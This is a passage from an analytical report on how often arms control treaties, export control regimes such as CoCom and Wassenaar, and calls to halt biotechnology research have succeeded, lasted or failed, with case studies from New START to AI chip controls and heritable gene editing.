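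In 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention asked a group of experts whether verification was technically feasible. The experts examined 21 possible measures and concluded in 1993 that some of them, used in combination, could make the convention more effective. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995, and by March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, including biodefence sites. It would also have created an international organisation to visit some of these sites routinely and investigate suspected violations.

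The Bush administration rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention on 25 July 2001 and said that redrafting could not fix it. Biological weapons work can look much like vaccine production, and the administration argued that the protocol's site visits would not catch a country determined to cheat and could expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the rejection ended the talks. In December the United States proposed abolishing the negotiating group, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year because they could not agree on a response.

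Only the United States rejected the protocol outright, although Wan and colleagues write that "major powers" blocked it. Russia, China and Iran, among others, also had unresolved objections to parts of the text, so the protocol might have failed even with American support. It counts as *abandoned*, although in December 2022 the parties set up a working group whose topics include verification.

### New START

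New START had extensive verification and took effect within a year of signature, but it ended without a replacement. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it in April 2010, the US Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26 that December, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Each country could make 18 inspections a year, and the two exchanged detailed data on their forces every six months. Both met the limits by the February 2018 deadline.

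The treaty was due to last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. The two governments agreed to the full extension in early 2021, days before the treaty would have expired.

The inspections stopped almost six years before the limits expired. Both countries paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, during its war against Ukraine, and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. It promised to keep to the limits, but both sides stopped sharing data. For the last three years of the treaty, each government had to rely on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was complying.

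President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, Russian state television reported (Mamrov 2026, *Гатилов*). The American government preferred to seek a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein 2026) described a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they discussed a new treaty.

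Those discussions do not seem to have got far. In August a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue between the two countries. In late September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks (Blinova 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), which is far short of agreeing on new limits.

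### Treaties that ended early

New START ran for its full term. Four other major treaties had no expiry date, but the United States, Russia or both withdrew from them.

| Treaty | Entered into force | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | October 1972 | Limited US and Soviet missile defences | The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left on 13 June 2002 |
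| INF Treaty | June 1988 | Eliminated US and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | The United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile and left on 2 August 2019 |
| Open Skies Treaty | January 2002 | Allowed unarmed observation flights over members' territory | The United States left on 22 November 2020 and Russia on 18 December 2021; the other members remain |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | 1992 | Limited tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy weapons | Russia suspended its participation in December 2007 and left on 7 November 2023; NATO members then suspended theirs |

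Nelson's dataset includes eight agreements that limited American and Soviet or Russian nuclear missiles, warheads or missile defences. Two never entered into force, and the other six have all ended, after 5, 8, 15, 15, 30 and 31 years.

An arms control agreement can end without having failed. New START replaced SORT, a short 2002 treaty on deployed warheads, as planned. When START I expired in 2009, both countries said they would keep to its terms until they had a replacement. Governments often expect to negotiate further cuts, which may be why only three of the 11 purely nuclear agreements in Nelson's data were meant to be permanent, compared with 20 of all 35. The present situation is unusual because no successor is being negotiated.

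Of Nelson's 35 agreements, 24 (69 percent) were still in force in 2013. Removing the INF Treaty and New START, which have since ended, leaves 22 (63 percent). Also removing the Open Skies and CFE treaties, which remain formally in force without Russia, leaves 20 (57 percent).

### Which agreements lasted longer?

Nelson found that states were less likely to withdraw from broad agreements with many transparency measures. Each agreement received a score from 0 to 7, with one point for being broad and one for each of six features, such as verification, data exchange and regular review conferences. Withdrawal became less likely above a score of 3.

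This result rested on very little evidence, because few states had withdrawn from any agreement by 2013, and later events have counted against it. The INF, CFE and Open Skies treaties all had extensive transparency measures, which Nelson had credited for the CFE Treaty's durability. At least one of the most important members of each treaty has since withdrawn.

Budlong found nearly the opposite, that agreements without verification tended to last longer. But this finding has serious problems. An agreement had to last more than 24 years to count as long-lived, so none that took effect after 1996 could qualify by 2021. Budlong also treated agreements with successors as still in force, so even the five-year SALT I agreement counted as long-lived. The agreements without verification also include supplier groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which have lasted for decades but limit exports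 rather than their members' own weapons.

Another weakness is that Budlong recorded verification only as present or absent. The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Trust but Quantify* takes a more promising approach, scoring 31 agreements on features such as how much access inspectors have and whether inspections are automatic or only on request. We cannot tell from Nelson's and Budlong's results whether verification makes agreements last.

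The involvement of outside states is more strongly associated with success. Lippert (2025), in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, studied 19 agreements since 1918 that limited conventional forces in Europe and took effect. Lippert rated nine as successes, six as partial successes and four as failures, based mainly on how long they lasted and whether the parties went to war over the issues they covered. States from outside the dispute had signed or helped carry out nine of the 19.

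| Outside states involved? | Success | Partial success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| No | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Of the agreements with outside involvement, only the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine failed. Lippert suggests that countries have more to lose from breaking an agreement when doing so also damages relations with a third country, and that outsiders can supply trusted information and help settle disputes. Giving more power to the body that runs an agreement was only weakly associated with success.

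Outsiders may not be the reason for the large contrast in the table. Four of the eight successes demilitarised or regulated particular places and did not try to balance the forces of major rivals. One covered Spitsbergen, one the Åland Islands and two the Turkish Straits. A fifth followed NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, and NATO troops stayed to enforce the agreement. The 2008 ceasefire in Georgia counts as a success because war has not resumed, even though Russian troops remain in two breakaway regions.

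How a country approves an agreement may also affect how long it lasts. The United States can make binding international agreements as treaties, which need two-thirds of the Senate, or as executive agreements, which need a simple majority in both houses of Congress or no new vote at all. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares the two using 7,966 American agreements on all subjects that were reported between 1982 and 2012. About 20 percent had ended by 2012. Treaties lasted longer, even after adjusting for subject, partner country and president. For a typical agreement, the estimated chance of breakdown during the period was 15 percent for a treaty and 50 percent for an executive agreement.

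Those two percentages are estimates for a defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan, so they are not average rates for arms control. Only 1 percent of the defence agreements in the data were treaties. Nyarko argues that the effort of winning over the Senate shows other countries that a president is serious. Presidents may also save the treaty procedure for commitments they already expect to last, in which case the procedure would do little to make them last. Senate approval also does not prevent withdrawal, as later presidents left the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties without asking the Senate again.

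## How often have export control regimes been agreed, and how strong were they?

Since 1949, governments have made nine well-known attempts to coordinate controls on exports of weapons and related technology. Seven led to an agreement, and six of those agreements still operate. The seventh, CoCom, was a Western committee that restricted trade with communist countries until it ended in 1994. It was the only one of the seven that let members block each other's sales.

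### How a supplier group works

Members of an export control regime agree on a list of goods and know-how to control, usually with technical thresholds such as the accuracy of a machine tool. Each government writes the list into its own law, and companies must apply for a licence before exporting anything on it. Each government decides applications itself, so two members may reach different decisions about the same buyer.

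Refusing a licence achieves little if the buyer can get the same product from another member, so governments tell each other about their refusals. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, also promise to consult a member that has refused a sale before approving the same sale themselves. CoCom was stricter, because a member generally needed the consent of all the others to sell embargoed goods to a communist country.

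A few suppliers can usually agree faster than all states can. They often have similar security interests, and the states they want to restrict do not take part in the talks. Each supplier mainly worries about losing sales to the others, and a common control list reduces that risk. Their agreements are also political commitments, so they do not need ratification. The Australia Group first met about two months after Australia proposed it in 1985, while the talks on the Chemical Weapons Convention continued for another seven years. But suppliers outside a group have promised nothing and can make the sales its members refuse.

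### Nine attempts

| Group or talks | Trigger | Time from proposal to agreement | Members (latest or final) | What negotiators dropped or left out | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Start of the Cold War | About a year, to 1949 | 17 | Some goods on the longer American list | Adopted |
| Zangger Committee | Non-Proliferation Treaty's rule on nuclear exports | 3 years, to 1974 | 39 | Dual-use goods | Adopted |
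| Nuclear Suppliers Group | India's nuclear test of 1974 | About 3 years, to 1977 | 48 | Inspection of all the buyer's nuclear sites, added in 1992 | Adopted |
| Australia Group | Iraq's use of chemical weapons | About 2 months, in 1985 | 42 states and the EU | Nothing major | Adopted |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Spread of missile technology | About 4 years, to 1987 | 35 | Crewed aircraft | Adopted |
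| Wassenaar Arrangement | End of the Cold War | 2 years, to 1995 | 42 | CoCom's veto and advance notice of sales | Weakened |
| Hague Code of Conduct | Missile tests in the late 1990s | About 2 years, to 2002 | More than 140 | Incentives for giving up missiles | Adopted |
| US–Soviet arms transfer talks | Growing arms sales to poorer countries | No agreement, 1977–79 | 2 | Everything | Abandoned |
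| Five-power arms transfer talks | Gulf War of 1991 | No lasting agreement, 1991–92 | 5 | Advance notice of sales | Abandoned |

Seven of nine attempts ended in agreement, a rate of 78 percent (95 percent interval 45 to 94 percent), which is close to the rate for formal arms control talks. This figure is probably too high, because allies can turn down a proposed group in private, and those failures can be missing from the count.

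The supplier groups were not meant to be treaties, so their voluntary form is not counted as a weakening in the table. The Hague Code is a borderline case. It is not a supplier group, and its members agree only to show restraint over ballistic missiles, report on their programmes each year and announce launches in advance. These modest commitments help explain why so many states could join.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group became stricter over time. Its 1977 guidelines required inspections only of what members exported, because France and West Germany opposed a stricter rule that would have limited sales to states that opened all their nuclear sites to inspectors. Someone classifying that proposal in 1980 would have marked it *weakened*. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, and in 1992 the group adopted the stricter rule along with a list of dual-use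 goods. In 2008 the members exempted India from the rule, although they had formed the group in response to India's nuclear test. The older Zangger Committee also remains active and published a new edition of its list in November 2025 (Chaudfontaine Newsletter, 2025).

Both failures concerned conventional arms, which the participants wanted to keep selling. In the US–Soviet talks, the Carter administration wanted to begin with Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. When the Soviet side tried to raise East Asia and the Persian Gulf in December 1978, the Americans refused to discuss them, and the talks never recovered. In the five-power talks, the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who supplied most of the world's arms, agreed on general guidelines in October 1991 but not on advance notice of sales. China stopped attending after the United States decided in September 1992 to sell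 fighter aircraft to Taiwan. Since the guidelines survived on paper, a more generous coder could mark these talks *weakened*, raising the agreement rate to eight of nine.

### From CoCom's veto to Wassenaar's voluntary rules

CoCom's members shared an opponent and depended on the United States for their defence. Under a 1951 American law, countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc also risked losing American aid. Even so, the members often disagreed. They shortened the embargo list in 1954, and in 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter rules for China, with most of the others soon following. Members also approved most requests for exceptions, so the veto was less strict in practice than on paper. Nor could it stop fraud, and in the early 1980s a Japanese company used false licence applications to sell the Soviet Union machine tools for making submarine propellers.

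The end of the Cold War removed CoCom's purpose. Its 17 members wanted to give Russia better access to advanced technology and began negotiating a successor in November 1993, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a history by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. CoCom closed in March 1994, before they had finished. They agreed on the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 1995, and it began work the following year with Russia as a member. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took over CoCom's atomic energy list, and a narrower list of dual-use goods replaced the industrial list.

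Wassenaar's members agree on one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods, and exchange information about sales and refusals. Each government decides for itself how to apply the lists (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The United States had wanted members to give advance notice of sensitive arms sales, but other exporters resisted. A member may approve a sale that another has refused, but for the more sensitive dual-use goods it must tell the other members if the refusal was recent.

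A single member's objection could stop a sale under CoCom, whereas under Wassenaar it can stop a new control but not a sale. CoCom also needed unanimity to add items to its lists, but its members were allies, while Wassenaar's include states with opposing interests. Wassenaar probably could not have kept CoCom's rules, because Russia was unlikely to join a group that could veto its exports and the Western members no longer agreed on whom to restrict.

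### Intrusion software

Wassenaar's members added surveillance technology to the dual-use list in December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. One entry covered products for creating, delivering or operating "intrusion software", which gets around a device's protections to extract data or take control.

Security researchers use similar tools to find and fix flaws. When the US Commerce Department published a draft rule in May 2015, companies and researchers objected that they might need licences to report a flaw to a colleague abroad. The department withdrew the draft, and the United States asked Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted information shared to disclose flaws or respond to attacks, and narrowed the description of the controlled software. The United States brought its own version into force in 2022, more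 than eight years after the original agreement.

The changes weakened the text but kept the main limit on spyware exports. They mostly corrected a definition that negotiators had written too broadly.

### Wassenaar since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, most of Wassenaar's members imposed sanctions on Russia, but they still needed its consent to update the lists. They cannot remove Russia, because Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member and makes all its decisions by consensus.

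A Russian veto kept several proposed items off the control lists, according to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by a Stockholm research institute. A growing number of states and the European Union responded by adopting the controls separately. Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* names the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom among the countries that had already introduced their own controls. Many of these controls cover quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. Russia has also blocked new members, including Montenegro, according to a Montenegrin government document quoted in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

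Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can still agree on uncontroversial changes. *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer matter militarily. The trade publication WorldECR (2024) reported that the United States and its allies have discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" without Russia. So far they have mostly copied controls into their national lists, which avoids Russia's veto but leaves gaps wherever a supplier country does not adopt the same controls.

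### Chips and chipmaking tools

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It acted outside Wassenaar, where Russia could have objected. American restrictions on equipment could not work well alone, because Dutch and Japanese companies also make essential tools. The Dutch and Japanese governments agreed in January 2023 to add controls and did so later that year. The three countries have never published an agreement, so the table above omits this case.

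The most important company is ASML, a Dutch maker of the machines that print patterns on chips. It has never shipped China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Netherlands also limited exports of some older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines in 2023 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group that wants tighter rules, argues that gaps between American and allied controls let Chinese chipmakers import hundreds of DUV machines and use them to make advanced chips.

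The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, is meant to close these gaps. It would give allies 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies, on the grounds that the tools depend on some American technology (ChinaTalk, *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*). The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners".

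A similar attempt failed in 1982, when President Reagan extended American controls to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the controls within five months.

American policy on exporting AI chips to China has changed repeatedly. The government halted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet earlier export limits, in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher (2025) in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In January 2026 it began considering licences for the more powerful H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Huamani and Rugaber (2026) report in *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* that by 11 May the government had approved the export of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD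 chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested. These approvals do not show how many chips the companies received, and in November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

The Commerce Department tightened the rules again that month. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which let them use advanced chips without importing any. An interim rule issued on 16 November requires licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. It takes effect after 90 days, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The United States can loosen or tighten these rules alone, whereas CoCom's members needed each other's consent to relax its embargo.

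Congress may write some of the restrictions into law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach the MATCH Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. One of the other two would ban sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The second would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, which some proposed AI treaties also rely on. Negotiators had already softened the MATCH Act by replacing a ban on servicing restricted tools in China with a licence requirement. On 8 December, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego considered the bill too broad and thought it might be delayed until 2027.

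### Do export controls delay their targets?

Export controls have probably delayed some programmes by years, but their effect is hard to separate from other causes. India's work on cryogenic rocket engines, which burn very cold liquid fuel, is one of the clearer cases. India signed a contract with a Russian organisation in 1991 for engines and the technology to make them. The United States objected under the missile regime's rules, and in 1993 Russia agreed to supply engines without the technology. India first flew its own version successfully in January 2014, and the control probably contributed to the delay.

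Condor II, a ballistic missile project involving Argentina, Egypt and Iraq, collapsed around 1990. Missile controls made European parts harder to get, though Argentina was also short of money and under American pressure. It is less clear how much CoCom's embargo slowed Soviet computing. Soviet industry began producing copies of IBM's System/360 computers in the early 1970s, several years after the originals came out, but central planning would have slowed it anyway.

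The main objection to controls is that they push the target to develop substitutes. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limiting sales would make Chinese competitors build their own tools faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, since it expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, but the argument has some support. In 2015 the United States blocked sales of Intel processors for Chinese supercomputers, and the following year China unveiled the world's fastest supercomputer, which used Chinese processors. The ban made those processors more valuable, but Chinese engineers had started developing them before it was imposed.

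The evidence from China's chip industry is mixed. SMIC, its leading manufacturer, was making 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines by 2022, about four years after its Taiwanese rival TSMC. SMIC had also been about four years behind on an earlier generation, so the gap does not measure how much the controls delayed it. The lack of EUV machines should matter more for later generations, which are much harder to make without them.

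Smuggling also reduces any delay. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers containing its chips into China, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

Export controls can delay a country's progress while encouraging it to develop substitutes. Buyers who expect foreign supplies to continue have less reason to pay for an inferior domestic product, but a cut-off gives domestic producers guaranteed customers. The objection that controls encourage substitutes is therefore strongest when the target country has a large market and already makes something close to the restricted product. It is weaker for EUV machines, which took ASML and its suppliers decades to develop.

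## How often have calls to halt biotechnology research become international rules?

Apart from calls concerning biological weapons, no call to halt a line of biotechnology research has produced a binding worldwide rule. Several have led to short voluntary pauses, national restrictions or treaties among European states. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) notes that many people still regard one of these pauses, on genetic engineering experiments in 1974, as a model for handling an uncertain risk.

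### Pauses, national restrictions and international rules

In a voluntary pause, scientists agree among themselves to stop certain experiments for a time. The pause can start within weeks and cover laboratories in many countries because no government has to approve it. It has no legal force, so it lasts only as long as researchers and the journals and funders they depend on are willing to support it.

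National restrictions include laws, regulations and conditions on public funding. From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Laboratories with private money could legally continue. The US barrier to gene-edited babies is a clause in the federal spending bill. Since 2015, it has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve heritable changes to embryos (Darnovsky, 2019, *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification*). Congress has to renew the clause every year, and in 2019 some members tried to drop it.

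International rules apply to several states. They may be binding, like treaties, or only advisory, like most UN declarations.

Similar national laws can look like an international rule. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) cites a 2020 survey of 96 countries, in which 70 had clear policies against creating gene-edited children and none allowed it. In practice this is close to a worldwide ban, but most of these governments could change their policies without breaking a promise to any other country.

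### Twelve calls for restraint

| Proposal | First formal version | Kind of limit | Status in late 2026 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | 1974: defer two types of experiment | Voluntary pause | Ended after about seven months | Adopted |
| Asilomar safety rules | 1975: match precautions to risk, defer the most dangerous work | National guidelines | In use from 1976, later relaxed | Adopted |
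| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 | 1994: no heritable changes to the human genome | Regional treaty | In force since 1999 in about 30 European states, but not Britain or Germany | Adopted |
| European cloning protocol | 1997: no cloning of human beings | Regional treaty | In force since 2001 | Adopted |
| Sterile seeds | 1999: no field tests until there is enough safety data | Non-binding decision | Agreed in 2000, reaffirmed in 2006 | Adopted |
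| UN cloning convention | 2001: no reproductive cloning | Worldwide treaty | Became a non-binding declaration in 2005 | Weakened |
| Flu research pause | 2012: 60-day halt to work on more transmissible bird flu | Voluntary pause | Ended after about a year | Adopted |
| US gain-of-function pause | 2014: no new federal money for certain virus experiments | National funding ban | Lifted in 2017; President Trump ordered a new pause in May 2025 | Adopted |
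| Gene drive moratorium | 2016: no releases into the wild | Non-binding decision | Refused in 2016 and 2018 | Abandoned |
| First call on heritable editing | 2019: no gene-edited children for about five years | Parallel national pledges | Governments never made the pledges | Abandoned |
| Mirror bacteria | 2024: do not create them | Professional norm, backed by funders | No international rule | Too recent |
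| Second call on heritable editing | 2025: no gene-edited children for ten years | Moratorium backed by stronger laws | No international agreement | Too recent |

Seven of the ten calls old enough to code were adopted, or 70 percent (95 percent interval 40 to 89 percent). Only three of those seven produced international rules: two treaties among European states and a recommendation about seeds. The other four produced the two voluntary pauses, the Asilomar guidelines (which governments adopted separately) and the American funding pause (which was never meant to be international).

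Governments have hardly tried to make a binding worldwide rule to halt biotechnology research, so the lack of one does not show that such rules usually fail. Only the cloning proposal reached UN talks on a worldwide treaty. The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 is binding and open to all states, but it regulates trade in living genetically modified organisms and does not halt research.

The codes for sterile seeds and gene drives are debatable. Sterile seeds come from plants engineered so that farmers cannot replant what they harvest. Campaigners called for a complete ban in 1998, and if we judge the outcome against that demand, it is *weakened*. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of about half, so it can spread through a wild population. In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity refused a moratorium but agreed that any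 release should first go through a risk assessment, so a more generous coder could mark that proposal *weakened* instead of *abandoned*.

Selection bias probably inflates the adoption rate too, because few records remain of letters that colleagues ignored. Even the famous cases are few. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counts at least two occasions when scientists called for a pause until they could meet to discuss the risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found six cases, across all fields, that somewhat resembled AI development.

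### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford made some using a monkey virus that can cause cancer. Berg planned to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but postponed the experiment after another biologist, Robert Pollack, warned that modified bacteria might infect laboratory workers.

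By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had found a much easier way to combine DNA and had used it to give *E. coli* resistance to an antibiotic. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the academy set up a committee led by Paul Berg.

On 26 July 1974 the committee published its answer, a letter in the journal *Science*. In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

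- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

They asked only for caution in a third area, inserting animal DNA into bacteria. They also proposed an international meeting early the following year, which gave the pause an approximate end date. They acknowledged that the dangers were potential and that there was little experimental evidence about them.

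Some scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided that most of the work should resume under safety rules.

The meeting's main principle was that precautions should increase with the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment. The lowest needed little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating, while the highest needed airlocks, filtered air and showers on leaving. Scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments remained on hold, including those with genes from highly dangerous microbes or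 genes for toxins. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) records that Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter, voted against the final document.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in July 1976, and similar bodies in other countries adopted their own rules. The NIH guidelines required one grade of weakened *E. coli* to be so fragile that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH made compliance a condition of its funding. It relaxed the guidelines over the following years as experience suggested that the dangers were small, and by 2015 they placed few limits on the work.

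The pause probably held because it required little of scientists. It lasted seven months and covered a small part of a small field, and those who called for it included the inventors of the technique. The guidelines that followed were backed by more than professional duty. The NIH funded the vast majority of American projects and could withdraw its money, and scientists knew that politicians might step in. Legislators proposed many controls in the 1970s. Congress passed none, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance in 1977, so the National Library of Medicine's statement that none became law is not quite right.

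The pause held only among scientists who worked openly. A Soviet delegation joined the consensus at Asilomar, but the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme went on to engineer antibiotic-resistant bacteria. The pause also never faced a hard test, because the risks turned out to be small and scientists never had to give up valuable research for long.

### The UN cloning convention

In August 2001 France and Germany asked the UN General Assembly to start work on a treaty against reproductive cloning (cloning to produce a baby). Almost every government opposed this, but they disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists create a cloned embryo to obtain stem cells and never place it in a womb.

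France and Germany wanted to ban reproductive cloning quickly and deal with cloning for research later. The United States, Costa Rica and dozens of other states wanted a single treaty against both, because they considered it wrong to create embryos in order to destroy them and feared that a narrow treaty would imply approval of the practice. Britain, Belgium, China and others would not accept a treaty that banned research they allowed.

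In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the subject for two years. The Assembly shortened the delay to one year, but the two sides were no closer in late 2004. To avoid another divisive vote, they gave up on a treaty and agreed to write a non-binding declaration.

States then argued over the wording of the declaration on human cloning. The final text called on them to ban all forms of human cloning in so far as they were "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Britain objected that "human life" could include embryos, which would make the text a call for a total ban. South Africa thought the language was deliberately ambiguous so that states could continue their research.

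| Vote on the declaration | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal committee, 18 February 2005 | 71 | 35 | 43 |
| General Assembly, 8 March 2005 | 84 | 34 | 37 |

The United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005) gives the February count, and the United Nations (2005) published the full roll call in March. Another 36 states were absent in March, so fewer than half of the UN's 191 members voted in favour. Germany and France had proposed the treaty, but Germany voted for the declaration and France voted against it. Britain, China, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea also voted against it, and several of them said it would not affect their policies on research cloning. Norway banned both kinds of cloning at home but voted against the declaration because the text lacked general support.

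All UN members agreed on the principle of the treaty proposed in 2001 but never negotiated a text, although BioNews' *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* says they agreed on its terms. Each camp later blamed the other. Britain's representative said the General Assembly had missed its chance because some states would not let others decide for themselves about research. Costa Rica's representative blamed a small group that had rejected any mention of human life.

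A treaty limited to reproductive cloning might still have been possible. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, had faced the same dispute in 1997. Its cloning protocol bans creating a "human being" genetically identical to another and lets each country's law define that term, so states could join without settling whether an embryo counts. But the protocol needed only a few willing states to take effect. At the UN, enough states supported a total ban to block a narrower treaty, and many of them preferred no treaty to a partial one.

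### The gene-edited children of 2018

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen places. He wanted to make the children resistant to HIV, which their father had. Doctors could already safely prevent a father from passing on the virus during fertility treatment, so the girls faced the risks of editing for little medical benefit. A third edited child was born the following year.

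He Jiankui's experiment broke Chinese health and science regulations. It also went against the organisers of a 2015 international summit, who had said that nobody should create gene-edited children until scientists had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement to go ahead. According to Zou and colleagues, the ethics committee at his institution did not follow the rules. Some other researchers knew about the work and did not stop it, which is one reason Vermeer considers the case a failure of governance.

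In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. The court had to rely on a law against practising medicine without a licence. China prohibited implanting edited human embryos only afterwards, through changes to its civil code and criminal law.

The international response was weaker. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a moratorium on heritable genome editing. *Scientists Call for an International Moratorium on Heritable Genome Editing* (Reints, 2019) reports that they wanted governments to declare publicly that they would not allow gene-edited children for about five years, rather than ban the practice permanently. Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, endorsed the proposal, but it split the field, as the title of Cohen's *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (2019) indicates.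 Many leading scientists thought a moratorium was unnecessary or unhelpful. Later reports by an international commission of science academies and by the World Health Organization recommended conditions and oversight but did not call outright for a moratorium.

Some professional rules became slightly looser. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable genome editing from "prohibited" to "currently not permitted".

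In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie announced plans for Manhattan Project, the first company to say publicly that it would try to develop gene-edited babies (NPR, 2025). Tie now runs another company, Origin Genomics, which aims to show that the benefits of editing embryos outweigh the risks. Creating gene-edited babies was still illegal in the United States in September 2026, according to *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (Stein, 2026).

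Three organisations that represent scientists and companies working on gene and cell therapies renewed the call for a moratorium in May 2025. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) also proposes stronger laws and withholding money and academic rewards from anyone who breaks the rules. The organisations have a commercial reason to support a halt, since a scandal over edited babies could damage trust in their treatments, which do not affect patients' descendants. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the statement has no legal force. That November, the groups responded to new commercial efforts by repeating their position in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

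### Mirror bacteria

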